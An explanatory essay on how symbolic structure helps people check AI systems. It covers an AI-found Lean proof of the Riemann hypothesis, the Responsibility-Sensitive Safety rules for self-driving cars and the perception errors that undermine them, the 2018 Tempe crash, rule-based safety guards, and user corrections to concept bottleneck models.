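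*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and distinguishes two ways of running it. When AlphaEvolve evolves search procedures, the final answer may come from several used in succession, each improving on the previous result, so no single program accounts for it. When it has to write one program that works for problems of every size, people have a better chance of finding the pattern in its solutions. In one such case, about the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction works and a third translated the proof into Lean.

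Later systems have improved the numerical results further. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the language model while it works on a single problem. One test was Paul Erdős's question about splitting the whole numbers up to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. A step function, which is a list of heights, gives an upper bound on the answer. The best human bound was 0.380927, using 51 steps. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924, and the new system lowered it to 0.380876 with an asymmetric function of 600 steps. Those 600 heights come with no explanation, so a mathematician has little to generalize from.

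### Libraries and the names in them

Long programs become more readable when their recurring parts have names. DreamCoder, described by Ellis, Wong and colleagues in *DreamCoder* (2021), builds a library of such parts by itself. It solves a set of small programming tasks, looks for code that its solutions share, and stores the most useful pieces as new functions for the next round. One of these functions picks a number from a list by its rank. A program that sorts a list is short when it uses this function, but would take 32 function calls if written in the original operations.

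Only someone who knows what the library functions do can read the short version. DreamCoder gives these functions numbers instead of names, so people had to study the code to write the English descriptions in the paper. A reader who has to look up "function 15", which uses "function 13", which uses "function 4", may do as much work as someone reading the long version.

LILO (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write names and descriptions for functions, based on each function's code and some examples of its use. For a function that matches a, e, i, o or u, the model produced the name "vowel_regex" ("regex" is short for regular expression, a text pattern). The researchers found that the names also helped LILO solve more tasks, because they are part of the input to the language model that writes new programs.

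Unlike the names in a rule engine, these names affect which programs the system writes, so a wrong name can lead LILO to write faulty programs as well as mislead the reader. Suppose none of the training words contained a "u", and the learned function matches only a, e, i and o. A language model could easily still name it "vowel_regex", because vowels are the familiar category closest to what the code matches. A later program that uses it to delete vowels would then leave "lunch" unchanged, and a person reading that program would see nothing wrong with it. Testing each function on a few cases that its name implies would catch such errors with very little effort.

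### Seventeen million lines of proof

In principle, a computer-checked proof has everything that advocates of symbolic methods ask for, because every symbol has an exact definition and every step follows from a stated rule. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

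On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s. It says that every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version runs to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

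The proof's validity was the easiest thing to establish, and checking it did not require anyone to follow the argument. Lean has a kernel, a program that accepts or rejects each step. Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's had one earlier in 2026, so people ran several independently written ones. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results they rest on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered a definition there. Two of the kernels that other checkers used come with their own formal proof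 that they cannot accept a false result.

Someone also has to know that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained this a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the variables be zero. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check is short because the statement fits in a sentence and was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement, and on November 21 they certified both the statement and the proof.

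For other theorems, it is harder to tell what has been proved, which limits the use of a valid proof. Buzzard points to a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of its most exotic groups. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

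### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Understanding why the theorem is true is a separate matter, and at first the proof's length looked like the main obstacle. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the original files contained any comments. Volunteers shortened the proof by about a fifth by removing unused code. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions.

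| Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 million |
| Original after trimming by volunteers | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition | 478,000, including about 300,000 of code |
| Compact edition | 113,000, including about 76,000 of code |

As with the pendulum formulas, the shorter version of the proof is not the more readable one. Both editions prove the same theorems, and Rubinstein's checks of the compact edition passed with six kernels. The rewriters made the compact edition as short as they could. They made the other edition for people who want to read the proof, and it has about four times as much code, plus documentation and a navigation guide.

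The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by comparison, takes 129 pages in print and became 13 million lines of Lean (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026). Nobody regards that theorem as mysterious, because Anthropic's model followed a published account from 1995 (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). Much of the length of both the Fermat and Riemann proofs comes from building known mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Jay puts the final argument at 6.6% of the original Riemann proof, which would still be more than a million lines.

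Mathematicians have begun to break that argument into parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into 14 components, one of which, an estimate, is hard. Very roughly, the estimate limits how large certain sums over the primes can become in arbitrarily distant ranges. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, those sums would exceed that limit. Zeros with real part between 0 and 1 are mirrored across the line at ½, so excluding them on one side also excludes them on the other. A number theorist can follow these last two steps, and computers have checked them separately, assuming the estimate.

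The difficult part is the estimate itself, which draws on several advanced branches of number theory at once. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the human explanation still has a gap that the Lean proof does not. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's summary that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

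Shortening the proof further may not make it much more readable. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026), who worked on the zeta function as a mathematician, found the new version much shorter but still not elegant. By November 27, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of definitions and results that the final theorem needs had fallen by only 1.5%. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who describes what is missing as a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

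Experts can understand a proof even when an AI found it. OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had worked through it within two weeks. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof connected old concepts in an unexpected way and introduced no new ones. It relied partly on techniques that some of its readers had pioneered, so they had the background to recognize what they were reading, like the students who recognized "grandparent" in a logic program.

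Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that about eight hours later, people using AI models had reported problems in it. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof published with it. Anyone reading the written proof would have been studying an argument that no computer had checked. A plain-language guide to the Riemann proof could also differ from the Lean code, so its writers need to tie each step to that code, as Rubinstein and the atlas have started to do.

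The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the Lean code is not really a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. That reasonably describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but as a definition it leaves no good word for what the Lean community certified, which is enough to settle that the hypothesis is true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, makes the more practical suggestion that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to new proofs of open problems.

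## Safety rules in self-driving cars that depend on learned perception

A computer can check a proof that a safety rule for self-driving cars prevents collisions. But the proof assumes that the car has the true positions and speeds of the other vehicles. On the road, the car has only estimates, which come largely from neural networks.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced the best-known rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted explicit rules partly because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility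 is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

For the rule about hitting a car from behind, RSS gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The hardest braking assumed for the front car is b_max. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

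The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's in the worst case the rule allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m during the response time and reaches 22 m/s, then needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

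When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response", as defined in RSS. It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that such collisions do not occur, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously.

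Anyone with a calculator can follow this rule, but someone has to choose its parameters. One of them, b_max, is how hard the front car can brake, which the rear car cannot determine. Setting b_max to infinity amounts to assuming that every car ahead is standing still, and the safe gap in the example grows to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about other people.

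### How a perception error gets into a correct rule

Suppose the front car is travelling at 15 m/s, but perception reports 20. At 15 m/s it would stop in about 14.1 m, so the safe gap is 81.5 − 14.1 = 67.4 m. A rear car that keeps the 56.5 m gap the rule requires for the reported speed is about 11 m too close. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that the rule requires, the rear car hits it at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). The rear car's log would record the gap as safe, because the calculation was correct for the reported speeds.

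This error is easy to catch if the car measures distance well, because the gap would shrink by 5 m every second even though the reported speeds were equal. Other errors produce no such contradiction. Perception has to supply several kinds of information, and a mistake in any of them can make a correct rule produce the wrong action.

| What perception supplies | Example of an error | What happens under the rule |
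|---|---|---|
| Objects | It misses the car ahead | No safe gap applies |
| Objects | It reports a car that isn't there | The car brakes for nothing |
| Class | It reports a pedestrian as a fixed object | The car expects no movement |
| Position | It reports a gap of 60 m that is really 50 m | The gap counts as safe |
| Speed | It reports 20 m/s instead of 15 m/s | The required gap is 11 m too short |
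| Lane | It places a stopped car at the roadside | The car does not brake |
| Signals | It reports a red light as green | The car assumes it has right of way |

A missed object is the most serious perception error, because the formula applies only when perception detects a car in front. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that nobody can guarantee compliance with the rule against hitting someone from behind if perception misses the car ahead. A false detection is usually less harmful, but it can make the car brake suddenly, which at high speed can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

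A small perception error can matter more than a large one if it changes how the car should respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the roadside, hard braking is unnecessary. A position error of 5 m, only 3.3% of the distance, can make the car mistake one case for the other. They conclude that developers should measure sideways errors relative to the lane.

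An object's class affects what the car may assume about it. A pedestrian standing in a residential street could accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brake at the same rate, moving 50 cm in total, so RSS requires the car to be able to stop more than 50 cm away. At a crossing where the pedestrian signal is red, the car may assume that someone waiting on the pavement will stay there. If perception misreads the signal, that assumption has no basis. Such mistakes can be systematic, as with the front end that learned to swap pedestrians and red lights.

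The braking values must also be estimated. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that they depend on friction between the tyres and the road, which a car may have to infer from uncertain data. If a wet road halves both braking values in the example, the safe gap rises from 56.5 m to 92 m. A car that treated the wet road as dry would leave a gap about 35 m too short, even if it detected every vehicle correctly.

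### The 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the system classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

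| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
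| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. It failed to predict her path because its predictions depended on how it classified her. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever her class changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

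Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict from their speed that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers were worried about sudden braking after false alarms, so another rule suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the system would brake with the maximum force it was allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. It reached this last step 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

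By the time the system recognized the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. But 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 m away and traveling at 44.8 mph. It could have stopped in about 42 m within the same limits.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified the pedestrian from 88 m away and braked early enough to avoid her.

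Volvo simulated its own automatic emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking rule more than perception.

The named classes made this crash much easier to explain because investigators could see when each classification changed and connect the wrong predictions to the discarded positions. The rules were just as readable before the crash, and an engineer could have seen from them that a change of class erased an object's history. But the engineer would have needed to test the perception system to learn that this could happen repeatedly within a few seconds.

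### Redundant sensors

One response to perception errors is to use several sensing systems that fail in different ways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving, compared with about one fatal accident per million hours for human drivers. They estimate that confirming such a low rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles. By August 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 200 million driverless miles (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), less than 1% of that distance.

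They propose three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each has a probability of at most p per hour of missing a danger, and the same probability of reporting one that does not exist. Then

P(a wrong majority vote) ≤ 6·c·p²

The number c measures how strongly the errors of two systems coincide. If the errors are independent, c is 1. The 6 comes from multiplying three pairs of systems by two kinds of error. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the bound is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. A developer would need only about 100,000 hours of data to test each system separately.

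The argument depends heavily on c. If c is 1,000, the bound is 600 times higher than the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras work less well in bad weather but don't react to those objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a camera tends to miss objects while lidar may report false ones. This is plausible, but testing each system separately cannot measure how often two fail together. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1,000, a given pair fails together about once in 10 million hours, so even ruling out a value of c that high would take a great deal of driving.

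The Tempe car had eight radars, a lidar unit and eleven cameras. Its radar and lidar detected the pedestrian well before the impact. The error came from the software that classified objects and predicted their paths, and another sensor would not necessarily have corrected it.

### Wider margins and monitors

If developers know how large the errors can be, they can add a margin to the rule. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests using separate variables for an object's true and perceived positions. The largest assumed difference between them then determines the margin. Suppose perception can misjudge the front car's speed by up to 5 m/s and the gap by up to 2 m. When it reports 20 m/s, the rule should assume 15 m/s and require a measured gap of 67.4 + 2 = 69.4 m. The proof then holds despite these errors,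 but it does not cover a car that perception misses entirely.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a related version of RSS, which requires an action to be safe in every situation that the uncertain perception allows. If perception cannot tell whether a stopped vehicle is in the lane or beside it, the car must brake to be safe in both cases. The probability that the action is safe is then at least as high as the confidence that the true situation is among those considered. An overconfident network would make that lower limit wrong.

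Wider margins also make a car less useful. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a following distance long enough for an icy hill would be far too long for flat, dry pavement, so nobody would want a car that always kept it. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proven distance. The car could still misidentify which region it is in.

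*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) used data for mobile robots to test a rule that stops a robot when a pedestrian's sideways distance is below a threshold, however far ahead the person is. The rule received hand-annotated positions instead of a perception system's output. It missed none of 73,026 dangerous events, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were necessary. It kept the robot standing still with nobody within the threshold for 22% to 52% of the time. Since the positions were correct, the unnecessary stops came from the rule itself.

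Runtime monitors, which check conditions while a system operates, can help locate a fault. *RTAMT* (2025) describes separate conditions for perception, planning and control. For example, the planning condition requires the planned path to stay a minimum distance from every obstacle, and the control condition requires the vehicle to follow that path closely enough. If only the planning condition fails, an engineer can start with the planner. The perception condition is harder to use on a public road, because calculating the error requires the true position, which is available in a simulator. The condition also allows short errors, which in one example may last up to five seconds, nearly as long as the whole sequence in Tempe.

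### Rules that need only occupied space

Another response is to write rules that depend less on perception. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected an obstacle in its path, and the fourth was the Tempe crash. They argue that a car does not need to classify obstacles to avoid hitting them. If it stays out of all occupied space, it avoids every pedestrian, even if the perception system classifies them as "bicycle" or "other".

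In their design, ordinary driving software with a neural detector controls the car. A second program uses geometry to separate lidar points on the ground from those on obstacles. If it finds an obstacle that the detector has missed and a collision is possible, a safety layer intervenes. The geometry is simple enough for the researchers to work out which obstacles the program will always detect. In a simplified version, it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

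y ≥ a·x + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The program then detects an obstacle half a metre high from up to 40 m away. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 40 m from about 17.9 m/s, ignoring its response time, so it should go no faster than that. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural detector. In simulations where the researchers deliberately introduced detection faults, they report that the safety layer responded predictably.

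A rule that considers only the space occupied now would have acted too late in Tempe, where the pedestrian reached the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before the impact. Bansal and colleagues therefore consider whether an obstacle and the car could reach the same place within the time the car needs to stop. This covers someone walking towards the lane, but it can also include someone waiting on the pavement. A driver passes such a person by making assumptions about how pedestrians behave, which requires knowing that the object is a pedestrian. A car also cannot determine from occupied space alone whether a light is red or whether a parked bus is letting children off.

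### Rule layers on end-to-end drivers

Many newer systems are end-to-end models, in which one network learns to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), one reason for the change is that engineers cannot write a rule for every rare situation. Developers can still add rules that check the model's output. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an earlier system, SafetyNet, that changes the network's planned path if that path is physically impossible for the car, breaks traffic rules or is likely to lead to a collision. The paper's own safety layer combines a planner with a knowledge graph. It avoids vision-language models because they can be slow and may hallucinate.

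*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed results for a rule layer of this kind. The guard receives each command from a trained driving network just before the car carries it out. Five rules limit the command, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If the command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest allowed command.

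Most of the rules are based on the highest speed at which the car can stop in time, √(2·b·d), where b is its braking deceleration and d is the distance to the hazard. For a red light 20 m away and braking of 4 m/s², that speed is 12.6 m/s. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the network outputs a command to accelerate, the guard makes the car brake without changing the steering. An engineer can trace the change to the red-light rule.

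The guard gets its information about the scene from the same network calculation that produces the command. If the network misclassifies a red light as green, the command and the rule that should correct it are both based on that error. When the network's confidence in a red light is low, the guard restricts the car less. The main exception is a separate radar check for solid objects of any kind. In one test, the network classified a painted wall as open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar detected the wall.

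The researchers tested the network with and without the guard on 100 simulated routes that had unfamiliar objects and layouts, running each route three times.

| Share of runs on unfamiliar routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed without failure | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
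| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard reduced collisions, although some of the numbers are small. Pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9 in 300 runs, and vehicle collisions from about 14 to 10. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the share completed without failure fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The overall driving score, which also penalizes delays, fell from 90.2 to 86.7, so the guard sometimes intervened unnecessarily.

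Better perception might help more than better rules. On the same unfamiliar routes, an expert driver based on a rule-based planner completed 95.3% of runs when given the true state of the simulated world. Perception may explain only part of the gap between this planner and the guarded network, because they also differ in other ways. PlanT 2.0, another driver with access to the true state, completed 58.0%, which shows that correct information doesn't guarantee good driving decisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their guard acts only on the perception system's output and cannot produce a safe route if the network has not planned one.

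### What companies claim and regulators have found

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a generative model that proposes the car's path and a separate onboard layer that verifies it. In an August post, Waymo (2026) warned that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" and presented its validation layer as essential for expanding safely, but it also called that layer "AI-based". A second model can catch the first one's mistakes if the two don't often fail together. But unless the second model applies explicit rules, people have to explain its decisions too.

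Waymo's robotaxis broke one of the simplest traffic rules in Atlanta and Austin when they drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo updated its software and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On November 6, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query …* says that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

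If the validation layer checks every proposed path, as Waymo says, it must have allowed these cars to pass the buses. Perception may have missed the flashing lights, or the system may have detected them and still chosen the wrong action. Investigators cannot tell which from the violations alone. They would need a record of what the system detected at each moment, like the one from Tempe.

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The review began in October, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. The file lists four incidents and no crashes. A speed limit is an easy rule to write, but to apply this one, a car has to determine that it is in a school zone and that the lower limit is in force.

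## What a symbolic layer lets people correct and prove

Suppose two robotaxis drive through a school zone at 40 mph while a 25 mph limit is in force. The first is controlled by an end-to-end model. The second is controlled by a hybrid whose symbols normally match their names, with a rule that caps the speed at 25 mph when "school zone" and "limit in force" are both true. An engineer investigating the first car has the camera images, the speed and millions of parameters. For the second, the engineer can also compare the values of the two symbols at each moment with the images.

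### Finding the faulty part

The engineer can replace the reported symbols with correct ones and replay the drive. If the car now slows to 25 mph, the fault was in perception. The front end may have missed the flashing lights on the sign. If the car still drives at 40 mph, the rules are wrong, whether or not the symbols were wrong too. Perhaps someone wrote the rule to apply only when children are visible.

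The engineer can fix a faulty rule by editing it, without retraining the network. To fix a faulty school-zone symbol, the engineer has to retrain the network on more pictures of school-zone signs, but the rules can stay as they are. If the same network supplies other symbols, retraining may change them too, so the engineer has to retest them. The end-to-end model also needs more pictures of school zones, but retraining it could change how the car drives anywhere, so the engineer has to retest all of the car's driving.

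The replay can also reveal a missing symbol. If a crossing guard holds up a handwritten sign and the system has no symbol for it, the car may drive on even though every existing symbol is correct. The developer then has to change both the network and the rules.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, partly because purely neural systems can produce outputs that violate constraints. They also argue that large language models reason unreliably. That claim is less convincing now, but hybrids' advantage in locating errors does not depend on it. Belle and Marcus also warn that hybrids are no magic solution for trustworthiness.

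### Correcting a symbol while the system runs

A person who notices a wrong symbol can overwrite it and have the system recompute its output, which is called test-time intervention. With written rules, the effect is predictable. For example, setting "limit in force" to true makes the speed cap apply. However, most of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which have learned output layers, so a correction may change the output in unexpected ways.

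Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted symbols with their recorded true values. For knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten symbols reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of symbols, where one group might be all the symbols for wing colour. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because the simulation did not include human mistakes in the corrections.

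Correct symbols can also make the output worse. In one X-ray model, training had weighted the grade much more heavily than the symbols, and replacing the symbols with their true values slightly increased the error. The output layer had adapted to the front end's distorted symbols. In another test, a simple linear output layer benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, although the two had been about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. A developer therefore has to test corrections directly, since accurate outputs and symbols do not guarantee that corrections will work.

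*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports more consistent results for models trained to limit the information that passes through their symbols. The models' accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected symbols, again in simulation.

Corrections would be especially useful for unusual inputs, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that corrections often fail on such inputs if the model can use information that bypasses its symbols. One such model, CEM, represents each symbol with a long list of numbers that can carry extra information about the image. With only a quarter of the usual bird symbols, it identified 74.4% of the birds, but noise in 5% of the pixels reduced this to 24.1%. Correcting every symbol did not restore such models to their normal accuracy, because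 the extra numbers still came from the noisy image. An ordinary concept bottleneck model recovers fully because its output layer receives only the symbols.

The researchers' own design, MixCEM, multiplies each symbol's extra information by

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

and p is the symbol's predicted probability. At p = 0.5, the model drops the extra information completely. At p = 0.99, it keeps about 92%. MixCEM responded much better to corrections on noisy images, but before any corrections it still identified only 29.7% of the birds at the 5% noise level. The formula also offers little protection if the network is confident about a symbol it has misread.

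### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested corrections by real users. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. They could see the model's symbols, such as "plaque" and "scale", and change them with sliders.

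Seven of the twelve participants used the sliders, making 93 changes during 32 of the group's 120 diagnoses. The changes generally made the symbols more accurate or left their accuracy the same, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate overall. Only 14 changes altered a diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, although a group of twelve is too small to rule out a useful benefit. Furby and colleagues conclude that people often adjusted symbols that had little effect on the model. Written rules might reduce this problem, because a doctor could see in advance which symbols affect the diagnosis.

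The model was right on 70% of the images. When participants made no changes, they agreed with it 81.8% of the time, which the researchers interpret as over-trust. When they did make changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, and the researchers suggest that using the sliders helped them judge how much to trust it. Both interpretations are uncertain, because someone who already doubts a diagnosis is more likely to use the sliders, and people can agree with a model without deferring to it if the same images are easy for both.

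In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model whose symbols described the cards. A move counted as correct if it matched a strategy guide. Half the participants had an accurate model, and the rest had one that sometimes misread the cards because its training images showed aces and sevens in a different style. The table shows the percentage of correct moves for the groups without pixel maps.

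| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and symbols | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders too, but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders too, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the symbols improved play (p = 0.042), but being able to change them with sliders had no significant further effect. The sliders may help when the model's symbols are often wrong, since people with the inaccurate model played better if they used the sliders. But participants chose whether to use them, so those who did may just have been more careful players.

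Furby and colleagues also cite a more successful example, a document recommendation system that became 20% to 47% more accurate when its users edited the symbols. According to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (August 2026), there was still very limited evidence that such explanations help people.

### What a proof covers

A symbolic layer also makes it possible to prove things about a system, but the proof may cover only part of it.

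| What someone proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|
| The output obeys the rules for every combination of symbols | That the symbols are true and the rules are right |
| The system is safe if perception errors stay within stated limits | That the errors stay within those limits wherever the system operates |
| Tiny changes to a particular image do not break a rule | That the rule holds for other images, and that the symbols match the scene |
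| A car brakes whenever a second network detects a stop sign | That the second network detects every stop sign |

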